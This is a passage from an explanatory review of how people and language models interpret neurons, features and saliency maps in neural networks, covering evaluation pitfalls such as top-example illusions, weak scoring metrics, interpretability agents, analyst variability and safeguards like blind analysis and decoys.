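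To find out how common this was, the researchers judged whether sets of ten sentences contained a pattern. Some sets were the top sentences for a neuron. Others were the top sentences for a random direction (a random mixture of all 768 numbers), and the rest were random sentences. Two people judged each set without knowing whether its sentences were top-ranked or random:

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
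|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a neuron | 25 | 20 (80%) | 2 (8%) | 3 (12%) |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 27 (82%) | 6 (18%) | 0 |
| Random sentences | 29 | 4 (14%) | 11 (38%) | 14 (48%) |

Most of the patterns people found in the top sentences were probably real, since they found far fewer in random sentences. But neurons produced these patterns no more often than random directions did. Bolukbasi and colleagues think this happens because BERT places similar sentences close together. The ten sentences furthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours, so they share a topic even if the direction has no consistent meaning. Across the four collections, each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns.

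The random sentences give some direct evidence of the projection problem. At least one of the two judges found a pattern in 15 of the 29 sets, although the sentences had not been chosen for activating a neuron. Some of these patterns may be real, because some topics are common within each collection. But in 11 of the 15 sets, the other judge found none. Judges also varied widely in how many patterns they reported, from an average of 0.56 per set to 1.6, and the paper attributes some patterns to an annotator's "(overactive) imagination".

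Some neurons did have a consistent meaning. The researchers divided each collection into five equal parts by a neuron's activity and counted how often common words appeared in each part. For about 1.6% of neuron-word pairs, the word became steadily more common as the neuron's activity rose in all four collections, or steadily rarer in all four. This would almost never happen by chance. The top ten sentences are a poor way to find such meanings. The main experiments covered only the last layer of one model, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same illusion.

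### Propose, predict and score

In OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) automated the naming of neurons. They applied the method to all 307,200 neurons in the largest version of GPT-2, an older language model with 1.5 billion parameters. *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes by Atkinson and Feucht (2024), describes the procedure.

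The researchers ran 50,000 pieces of text through GPT-2 and selected the 20 that made a neuron most active. GPT-4 received these texts, with the neuron's activity on each token (a word or part of a word), and wrote a short description of what activates the neuron. A second run of GPT-4, the simulator, received only the description and some text, and predicted the neuron's activity on every token. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activity:

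$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(s_t - \bar{s})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}}$$

where $a_t$ is the neuron's real activity on token $t$, $s_t$ is the predicted activity, and the bars mark averages. A perfect prediction scores 1 and a useless one scores about 0.

This is stricter than the usual practice with people, who can label a neuron "songs" without ever predicting anything from the label. OpenAI reports that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly and that people still wrote better ones than GPT-4. In layer 10, the average score was 0.147. More than 1,000 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but OpenAI calls most of these neurons "not very interesting".

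Bills and colleagues also proposed an intervention test, in which they replaced the neuron's activity with the simulator's predictions and measured how much GPT-2's output changed:

$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = s(x)),\, m(x)\big)\big]}{\mathbb{E}_x\big[\text{JSD}\big(m(x, n = \mu),\, m(x)\big)\big]}$$

Here $m(x)$ is GPT-2's normal output for text $x$, $n$ is the neuron's activity, $s(x)$ is the predicted activity and $\mu$ is the neuron's average activity. JSD, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, measures how much two sets of output probabilities differ. The result is 1 if the predictions work as well as the real activity, and 0 if they do no better than the average. The test takes a lot of computing, so the researchers mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

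### When a broad description scores well

EleutherAI, a research group that builds open tools for this work, gives the example of a feature that responds to "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". Suppose its activity is 10 then and 0 otherwise, and GPT-4 describes it as responding to "the word 'stop'".

In the top examples, every "stop" follows "don't" or "won't". The simulator predicts 10 for each "stop" and 0 for everything else, and the correlation is 1. In a large random sample of text, "stop" might appear 100 times, five of them after "don't" or "won't". The simulator would still predict 10 all 100 times and be wrong 95 times, and the correlation would fall to about 0.22.

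Precision and recall measure the two ways a description can fail. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that activate the neuron, here 5 out of 100. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the description, here all five. Top examples can reveal poor recall but not poor precision, because they all activate the neuron.

Scoring a description on a few random texts, as well as those that activate the neuron most, can still miss errors. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, consider a neuron that responds only to "2000" but is described as responding to "years 2000 and 2001". The published scores used five top-activating texts and five random ones. If one text in a thousand contains "2001", there is only a 0.5% chance that any of the five random texts will contain it. If none of the scored texts does,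 the description can score perfectly even though half of it is wrong.

### Testing the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. For each, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted the description and put them into sentences. They then checked whether the neuron responded. They also searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those tokens fitted the description. The researchers themselves checked the test sentences and found more than 95% valid.

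Average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. One neuron described as responding to "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not Thursday, and it also responded to something in a sentence about Philadelphia. The original scores did not help to identify the better descriptions, as the correlation between the two measures was −0.1. This correlation is weaker evidence against the original scores than it seems, because all 300 descriptions had original scores between 0.8 and 1, which leaves little variation to correlate.

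The test was also strict because it counted any activity above zero. GPT-4 had written the descriptions from each neuron's strongest responses, but they lost marks for missing weak ones. OpenAI had claimed only that the best descriptions covered most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior". The strict threshold could account for some of the low recall, but not for the poor precision, because more than a third of the inputs that fitted a description produced no activity at all.

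Huang and colleagues then tested whether neurons described as representing a concept affect what GPT-2 does with it. For example, GPT-2 might complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the value it has for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They swapped the values of groups of neurons in this way on tasks involving numbers, verb tenses and capital cities. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random, though their effect was somewhat larger on numbers.

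The descriptions were partly to blame for this, because the effect was much larger when Huang and colleagues chose neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words. The use of single neurons may also have contributed, since a concept may be spread over hundreds of them, and Huang and colleagues agree that single neurons are a poor unit of analysis. OpenAI had already acknowledged that its descriptions cover only the text that activates a neuron and leave out what the neuron does next.

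The descriptions were also often vague, and more than 30% contained the phrase "related to". "Mentions of pizza and related food items" could cover all Italian food or only toppings. Readers have to decide which, and may choose the meaning they expected, so the projection problem can return even when GPT-4 writes the description.

### Better units and better scores

Later researchers responded partly by describing the features of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, because many neurons respond to several unrelated things and no short description fits them. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that represents a layer's activity using a much larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Ideally, each feature has one meaning.

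They also changed how they score descriptions. In detection scoring, a language model reads a description and picks out the texts that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees texts with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens are the ones that should activate the feature. Both methods take less compute than predicting the feature's activity on every token, and both include texts that don't activate the feature.

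Many scores used to evaluate explanations remained weak. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) put 19 evaluation methods into one framework and applied two checks, one for missing labels and one for extra labels. Scores based only on highly activating inputs failed, as did scores based on a mix of top and random examples. Switching to human judges would not fix this by itself. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that most human evaluations also look only at the top inputs, so they measure recall but not precision.

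Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) made a more basic check in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (earlier titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*). They trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of the same models with random weights, a comparison similar to the one Adebayo and colleagues had made for saliency maps. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a version of Llama 3.1 describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

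For the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. As a control, the researchers replaced each occurrence of an input word with fresh noise, and scores fell close to chance. The scoring method therefore didn't give high scores to everything, and its scores reflected something that random networks also have.

That something seems to be individual words. Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity is spread over different tokens, using the entropy

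$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

where $p_v$ is the share of the feature's activity that falls on token $v$ in its top examples. A feature that responds only to "stop" has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, which fits the idea that later layers represent more abstract things. In the random models it stayed lower.

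"Responds to the word 'stop'" may therefore accurately describe a feature in a network that has learned nothing. A high score for that description is not evidence that training produced the feature.

Earlier results partly disagree with this finding. Bricken and colleagues found that such scores separate trained one-layer networks from random ones, and Karvonen and colleagues found that autoencoders extract much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that the gap was also clearer in their smaller language models, and that concepts in chess may not appear as rarely and distinctly as words do. They don't claim that autoencoders find nothing in trained models. The phrase "do not distinguish" in their title is too sweeping, but the paper gives good reason to score a random network alongside the trained one.

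### Agents that design their own experiments

An interpretability agent is a language model that chooses experiments, runs them with software tools, and uses the results to choose the next ones. One of the first, MAIA, could generate and edit pictures to see what activated a neuron in a vision network. Atkinson and Feucht report that for artificial neurons with known meanings, human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to those from an earlier one-step method, and marginally preferred them to descriptions written by people.

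Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, introduced InterpAgent, which tests each proposed description on 12 inputs that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that should not. It then ranks the descriptions on seven measures and revises them. In one case, a language model working only from top examples had described a feature as expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. The feature responded to informal French, and the revised descriptions reflected this.

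A revised description beat the original for 63.5% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79.2% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83.3% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But there were up to four revisions for each original. If an original and four revisions were equally good and ranked at random, a revision would come first 80% of the time, or 67% of the time with only two revisions. The win rates are therefore weak evidence that revising helps, and the result for GPT-4o mini might even mean that the average revision was worse than the original. A fairer test would give the original method the same number of attempts and score the winners on new inputs.

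Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, gave an agent the harder job of explaining the parts of circuits, which are groups of components that together perform a task. In one task, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.1, studied each component by changing the text or the component's output, using 14.2 tool calls on average. GPT-5 then matched its descriptions to those that human researchers had published.

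Across six tasks, the agent matched the published descriptions fairly well, but no better overall than the same language model answering in one step from a fixed set of results. By this measure, letting the agent design its own experiments brought no consistent gain.

Agreement with published labels turned out to be a doubtful measure. Researchers had described one component as attending to the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42%, so an agent that disagreed with the published label might have been right. The language models had also been trained on some of the answers. Claude could list the components of the "Mary and John" circuit and their roles without running any experiments, and GPT-5 showed signs of recalling it too. This was easy to miss because most of the agent's descriptions did not use the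 published terms.

The agent did use the experimental results, though it may have filled in gaps from memory. When the researchers mixed increasing amounts of noise into the results, its performance on that circuit fell sharply once noise made up more than 70% of them.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a check that needs no human answers. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's output. They used this to score, from −1 to 1, how well each grouping put similar components together. For the "Mary and John" circuit in GPT-2, the published groups scored 0.21, the agent's averaged 0.03, and random groups averaged −0.28. This check avoids the preferences of human judges, but it tests only the groups, so a coherent group could still have the wrong name.

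*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) used newer models, and the best correctly tagged 79% of components. For 17 components, people also rated whether each hypothesis followed from the observation behind it, on a scale from 0 to 2. The three proprietary models averaged 1.94. The fourth, a smaller open model called Qwen-3-Coder, often began with a valid but general observation and then added specific mechanisms that the observation did not support. Atrey and colleagues made a very similar criticism of human readers of saliency maps.

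### Which biases remain?

Automation almost completely removes the problem of fatigue. At one minute per neuron, a person would need 5,120 hours to name every neuron in GPT-2, and would probably be less careful by the end. Automation also makes the criteria easier to inspect, because researchers can save the instructions, examples, test inputs and scores. Other researchers can't tell from these records why a model wrote "pizza" rather than "Italian food", but they can rerun the procedure with different examples and see whether the answer changes.

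InterpAgent's 12 negative controls also guard against the human tendency to test only cases that fit a guess, as most of Wason's students did when they proposed number triples. Its instructions require inputs that shouldn't activate the feature, so it can't make quite the same mistake.

Small samples are a harder problem to fix. GPT-4 saw 20 of 50,000 texts, or 0.04%, and someone chose the 50,000. If those texts had all been Quora questions, a language model would probably have called BERT's neuron 221 a song neuron too. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which an automated method called SASC had to describe functions whose meaning the researchers knew. It succeeded for 88% of them, but for only about 67% when the researchers restricted the texts it could draw on. Running the same procedure on several collections of texts takes little work and would catch some of these errors.

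Another way to depend less on top examples is to change the feature and describe the effect. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) does this in models that process both pictures and text, by artificially activating a feature and having the model describe the result. Descriptions that drew on both this intervention and the top images did better on four measures. The description still has to be in words, and OpenAI acknowledges that a feature may not correspond to anything people have words for.

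Language models learned from human writing, so their descriptions may favor the same familiar concepts that people do. The description that named a topic but missed the French looks like an example. But it is a single case, and none of these experiments measured this bias directly. Researchers could measure it by building features with known meanings, some familiar and some odd, and comparing how often the models describe each kind incorrectly.

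Errors shared by the proposer and the scorer are easier to identify. The original OpenAI score has some protection against them because it compares predictions with the neuron's real activity, so two runs of GPT-4 can't earn a high score just by agreeing with each other, as two human readers of a saliency map can. Both runs may still interpret a vague phrase in the same way when a person would interpret it differently, so "related to pizza" could help GPT-4 predict the activity well but mislead a person.

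The protection is weaker when a language model also writes the test inputs. If an agent's hypotheses don't include a response to French, it may write all 24 of its inputs in English, and then its tests can't show whether any of its descriptions wrongly leaves out French. There is no protection when another language model judges the description against a published answer instead of against the network. Using a judge from a different company doesn't guarantee independence, since Claude and GPT-5 had both apparently learned the "Mary and John" circuit from the same literature.

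## Which human judgements remain, and how can their bias be checked?

People still make decisions at every stage of an automated analysis. The last decision is whether a feature is legitimate, which requires knowledge that no saliency map contains. Investigators can check most of their decisions by separating exploration from confirmation. They can look for possible cues in any way that seems useful, then state a claim and test it on data that played no part in suggesting it.

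### One analysis from start to finish

The search for artifacts in ImageNet by Anders and colleagues shows how much a clustering program leaves to people. They chose layer-wise relevance propagation as the attribution method, and then had to choose its rules. They used one rule near the network's output, another near the input, and this one in between:

$$R_{j \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_j(w_{jk} + \gamma w_{jk}^{+})}{\sum_{j'} a_{j'}(w_{j'k} + \gamma w_{j'k}^{+})}\, R_k$$

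where $R_k$ is the relevance of neuron $k$, $a_j$ is the activation of a neuron that feeds it, $w_{jk}$ is the weight between them, and $w_{jk}^{+}$ is the same weight with negative values set to zero. The investigator picks the number γ. At 0 this is the basic rule, which gave the two inputs of the toy network scores of 5 and 1. With γ = 1 the scores are 4.4 and 1.6, and as γ grows they approach 4 and 2.

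Someone has to choose the layer, the resolution of the maps, the number of groups and how to measure similarity, including how many neighbours each map links to. In their preprint, Anders and colleagues used four neighbours for the coloured digits and ten for ImageNet.

The investigators chose which groups to examine by looking for ones that lay far from the rest on a scatter plot. They also examined the group of mannequins wearing stoles, which was less separate than their other examples and which a strict rule might have excluded.

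Anders and colleagues called another group of stole pictures "rounded corners", but every picture in that group also showed the same person wearing the same blue stole. They used a concept activation vector learned from these pictures to try to make the network ignore the corners, and the result depended on the layer. At layer 4 the corners became less relevant, but at layer 10 the stole lost most of the relevance and the corners gained some. They conclude that example pictures alone can't define this artifact. The name described one of at least three things the pictures had in common, and the clustering gave no way to tell which was the right one. Adding rounded corners to every validation picture hardly affected the network's accuracy.

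### Why a map can't show whether a feature is legitimate

Anders and colleagues also trained a network on ISIC 2019, a collection of photographs of skin lesions. Colourful plasters appear beside the lesion in only one class, melanocytic nevi, which are harmless moles. The researchers learned a direction in the network that represented plasters and added it to the activations for every picture. At layer 10, the average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the average probability of "nevus" rose from 0.51 to 0.94. (The averages can add up to more than 1 because many of the lesions really are nevi.)

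This is good evidence that the direction pushes the network towards "nevus". Someone has to judge that to be a fault, which requires knowing that a plaster is not evidence of healthy skin and that a patient with skin cancer might wear one too.

Other features are harder to judge. Suppose a heatmap is bright on reddened skin around a lesion. A dermatologist might count the redness as a symptom, but if one clinic's lamps tint its photographs, the redness is an artifact. The map could look the same in both cases. The investigator has to judge whether the link between the feature and the label will hold wherever people use the network, which maps of the training pictures can't show.

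Expertise isn't always enough to decide whether a model should use a cue, because the decision depends partly on which mistakes people are willing to tolerate. A network that classified faces by gender used shirt collars as a sign of men, and Anders and colleagues suspected that it also used uncovered ears. They call the ears only "possibly" a Clever Hans cue. The cue might predict gender correctly on average and still lead to mistakes about women with short hair.

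### Seventy analyses of the same brain scans

Analysts' choices can change conclusions even in quantitative work, where nobody has to describe a picture. *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams* (Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues, 2020) measured this in brain imaging. The researchers gave 70 teams the same scans of 108 people making decisions about risk. Each team had up to 100 days to answer yes or no to nine hypotheses, each about activity in a particular brain region. The teams used their usual methods, and all but one had published this kind of research before.

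No two teams analysed the data in the same way. For one of the nine hypotheses, 84.3% of teams reported a significant result. For three others only 5.7% did, and for the remaining five, 21.4 to 37.1% did. Two teams picked at random would have disagreed about one of these five 34 to 47% of the time, depending on the hypothesis. Across all nine, an average of 20% of teams disagreed with the majority, where the maximum possible is 50%.

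Teams with very similar brain maps still gave different answers. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues suspected that the teams had used different significance thresholds and drawn the regions differently. They applied the same thresholds and boundaries to every team's map, but the results varied about as much as before, so earlier choices must have mattered too. Smoother maps were more likely to give a significant result. Some of the smoothness was a side effect of other steps, such as the correction for head movement, so an analyst can make an important choice without noticing it.

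Some of the variation came from mistakes. For two hypotheses, seven teams' maps were roughly the reverse of most others. Four of these teams had not properly separated the brain's response to possible winnings from its general activity during the task. *One data set, many analysts* (Kummerfeld and Jones, 2023) attributes part of the variation in such studies to avoidable pitfalls.

The study shows how much room investigators have to find what they expect, although it doesn't show that these teams did so. For each of the three hypotheses with the fewest positive results, only four of the 70 analyses reported a significant effect. But someone who drew ten of the 70 at random would have a 47% chance of getting at least one of those four, and could then report only that one.

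Researchers in the field also expected too many positive results. In a betting market, team members predicted that an average of 60% of teams would report a significant result for each hypothesis, but the true average was below a third.

None of the clustering studies described earlier gave the same maps to several teams. But a team choosing among just three attribution methods, four layers, three grid sizes and two measures of similarity could analyse one network in 72 ways.

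### Turning an impression into a claim that could fail

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) argue that research on explanations relies too much on intuition. They warn that visual inspection can serve as "a Rorschach test for a researcher", in which people see different things in the same inkblot. Visual inspection also gives researchers more freedom to choose which examples to exclude and which comparisons to report. The paper's main remedy is to state falsifiable hypotheses, which some possible result would contradict.

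They show this with neurons that respond selectively to one feature, such as curves. The claim that "feature-selective neurons are the foundation" of how a network functions is too vague to test. The claim that such neurons exist could be proved false, but finding some would mean little, because they might exist by chance. A better claim is that switching them off will reduce the network's accuracy. The strongest claim is that, on pictures containing the feature, accuracy will fall most when the most selective neurons are switched off. It also includes a rival explanation, that the network relies on combinations of neurons, and a prediction of what would happen if that were true.

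An investigator could test the impression that a network "looks at plasters" in the same way. A strong version of the claim is that covering the plaster lowers the "nevus" score more than covering an equal area of bare skin, and that pasting a plaster beside a melanoma raises that score. If the network uses only the lesion, covering either area should have about the same small effect, and adding a plaster should barely change the score. The investigator would also write down beforehand how large a difference counts.

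*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim about a fault needs a stable causal unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure. It finds that methods that intervene on a network meet this standard better than other approaches, though they still have structural limits. "Rounded corners" fails the requirement for a stable causal unit, because removing the direction affected the corners at one layer and the stole at another.

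An intervention can also test a narrower claim than the investigator intended. Leavitt and Morcos point out that switching off a neuron in a trained network can't show whether the network needed to learn that kind of neuron, because the rest of the network developed with the neuron present. They had avoided this problem in earlier work by training networks with a penalty on neurons that respond selectively to one class. The networks largely lacked such neurons, and some performed better.

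### A safeguard for each decision

The table pairs each decision in a clustering analysis with a way to check it. "Borrowed" means that the support comes from other fields.

| Decision | Safeguard | How to carry it out | Tested on model explanations? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which single maps to read | Random selection | Have a computer draw the images, and read every map drawn | In common use, and its benefit follows from probability |
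| Attribution method | Control networks | Compare the maps with those of a network with random weights or shuffled labels | Yes, though researchers dispute how to interpret the result |
| Layer, resolution and similarity measure | Choices fixed in advance, then results repeated under other settings | Record one main setting before seeing the groups, then report every other setting tried | Repetition yes, advance commitment borrowed |
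| Number of groups | Results repeated under other settings | Fix a range and report how often the same group appears | Partly |
| Which groups to open | Readers who don't know the hypothesis or ranking | Shuffle the groups, hide their scores and add decoys | Borrowed |
| What to call a group | Independent naming, decoys and intervention tests | Collect written names before any discussion, then change the named feature | Decoys and interventions yes, benefit of independent naming unknown |
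| Whether the feature is legitimate | Experts who don't know what the network uses | Ask whether the feature is evidence for the label before showing any map | Borrowed |

Random selection helps only with the coverage problem. Projection is a systematic error that doesn't shrink as the sample grows, which is the older sense of bias that *A survey on bias in machine learning research* (Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski, 2023) follows.

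Investigators may be tempted to adjust their settings after seeing the results. Particle physicists avoid this with blind analysis, in which someone modifies the data so that the scientists don't know their results until the analysis is mostly complete (Stanford News, 2015). Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* notes that this takes at least two people, a data manager who hides the outcome and an analyst who sets the analysis plan.

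For saliency maps, the data manager could withhold the photographs and give the analyst two sets of maps labelled A and B, one from the trained network and one from a network trained on shuffled labels. The analyst would try different grids and layers, write down the chosen settings and only then learn which set was which. If both sets form equally sharp groups, the groups are poor evidence of what the trained network learned. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) want more fields to adopt blind analysis, and they add that it exposes investigators to unexpected patterns and so encourages them to question their theories.

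Fixing the analysis choices in advance would stop a team from trying ten analyses and reporting the best, but Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues point out that different teams would still choose different analyses. They recommend a multiverse analysis, which means running many reasonable analyses of the same data. When they combined the teams' maps statistically, they found significant activity for eight of the nine hypotheses, although not always in the region the hypothesis named.

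A clustering program can run all 72 settings in the earlier example automatically. A source-tag group that appears in 65 of them deserves more confidence than one that appears in 9. But the 65 results aren't independent evidence, because they come from the same pictures and network. *Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes* reused maps from 55 of the 70 teams, and it also stresses that a multiverse analysis assumes every pipeline is correct. If all the attribution methods favour sharp edges, their agreement is weak evidence.

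**Controlling what readers know.** Forensic scientists face a similar risk of bias when they compare a trace from a crime scene with a suspect. *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making* describes linear sequential unmasking, in which an examiner records the features of the trace, such as a fingerprint, before seeing the suspect's print. After seeing that print, the examiner documents any changes to the first description. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that orders the remaining information by how biasing, objective and relevant it is. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because circular reasoning had contributed to its misidentification of a man named Mayfield.

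A reader of saliency maps could follow the same order. They would first see a photograph with the bright area outlined and describe what lies inside. Then they would learn the network's prediction, and finally the hypothesis. The software would save each version of their description. This order would help separate the effect of the prediction from that of the image, which the lung-screening study couldn't do.

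The evidence for this safeguard is indirect. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review in which 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines showed confirmation bias. The review establishes the problem in forensics but doesn't show that a fixed order solves it for saliency maps. *Decision-making at the crime scene* notes that it's unclear how investigators could follow the procedure at a crime scene. Software can control the order more easily, but a reader who sees a photograph of a horse will probably guess the model's prediction anyway.

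Forensic examiners can also use evidence line-ups, in which they have to find the right match among several decoys. For saliency maps, the decoys could be maps from networks with random weights, or randomly assembled groups of maps. In a similar test by Bolukbasi and colleagues, judges looked for patterns in sets of sentences without knowing which sets were random.

Decoys allow a rough estimate of how many patterns readers invent. Let $h$ be the share of real groups in which a reader reports a pattern and $f$ the share of decoys. If the reader notices every true pattern and invents patterns at the same rate in the remaining groups, the share of real groups with a true pattern is

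$$\pi = \frac{h - f}{1 - f}$$

Suppose a reader reports patterns in 16 of 20 real groups and 6 of 20 decoys. Then π is (0.8 − 0.3) / (1 − 0.3), or about 0.71, so about 14 of the 20 real groups contain a true pattern. The reader probably invented the other two reported patterns. The decoys have to look realistic for this to work, since a reader who can recognise them by their noise will treat them differently.

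Decoys can't show whether a reader gave a true pattern the right name. Anders and colleagues used a related control on the directions they had learned for the coloured digits. Removing the learned direction made the network more accurate on those digits, while removing a random one made it much less accurate. The learned direction therefore captured something relevant, but a name can still be wrong, as in the rounded corners example.

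Having several readers name a group independently can help check their bias. For the stole group, one reader might have written "rounded corners" and another "blue stole". If they had discussed the names first, they might all have settled on one. Names written separately become candidates to test. An investigator could square off the corners in one set of copies and recolour the stole in another, then see which change affects the network's output.

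### Trusting the program too much

Automation also adds a new source of expectations. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with possible matches that a computer had supposedly found. They judged a face as more similar when they believed the software had rated it as more similar. The researchers had assigned the ratings at random, so the ratings themselves affected how similar the faces looked. In this task, 74% of participants identified an innocent person as the criminal, though some of them might have done so without any ratings.

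A high separability score could affect readers in the same way. It could have affected Anders and colleagues, who used their own judgement as ground truth when they checked their ranking of ImageNet classes. Researchers could measure the effect by assigning random scores to the groups and counting how many artifacts readers report in those with high scores. None of the clustering studies described earlier did this.

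A low score can also mislead investigators. SpRAy missed a colour that a network had clearly learned to associate with the digit 8, but an investigator who assumes the program catches everything may stop reading maps once it finds nothing. Reading a random sample of maps from the lowest-ranked classes would guard against this and give investigators some idea of how much the ranking misses.

### What manual inspection is good for

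A person looking at heatmaps can notice effects that no metric was designed to measure. For example, Anders and colleagues added the direction for shirt collars to the gender network's activations at layer 10, then applied their correction to remove it. The average probability of "female" should have returned to its original 0.49, but it rose to 0.60. This showed that the correction had removed too much, but not what else it had removed. The heatmaps suggested an answer, because uncovered ears, which no measure in the experiment tracked, had become less relevant along with the collars.

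Leavitt and Morcos defend this use of inspection despite their criticism, and call intuition "an indispensable first step". People found both the source tags and the swimming-trunks artifact by looking at pictures.

While exploring, investigators can therefore pick the most striking maps, change the settings freely and follow hunches. They don't need to correct for every comparison as long as they present their findings as candidates. Most of the safeguards above matter more when investigators are confirming a claim. They then need a claim that could fail, and they need to record the settings and the threshold for success in advance. They also need to test the claim on pictures other than the ones that suggested it.

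The simplest way to get such pictures is to set some aside at the start, but this makes rare cues harder to find. If a cue appears in one picture in a hundred, a whole ImageNet class gives barely enough maps for the cue to form a separate group, and half the class would give too few. For such cues, it may be better to cluster the whole class and confirm the result on newly collected photographs, or on pictures from other classes with the cue pasted in.
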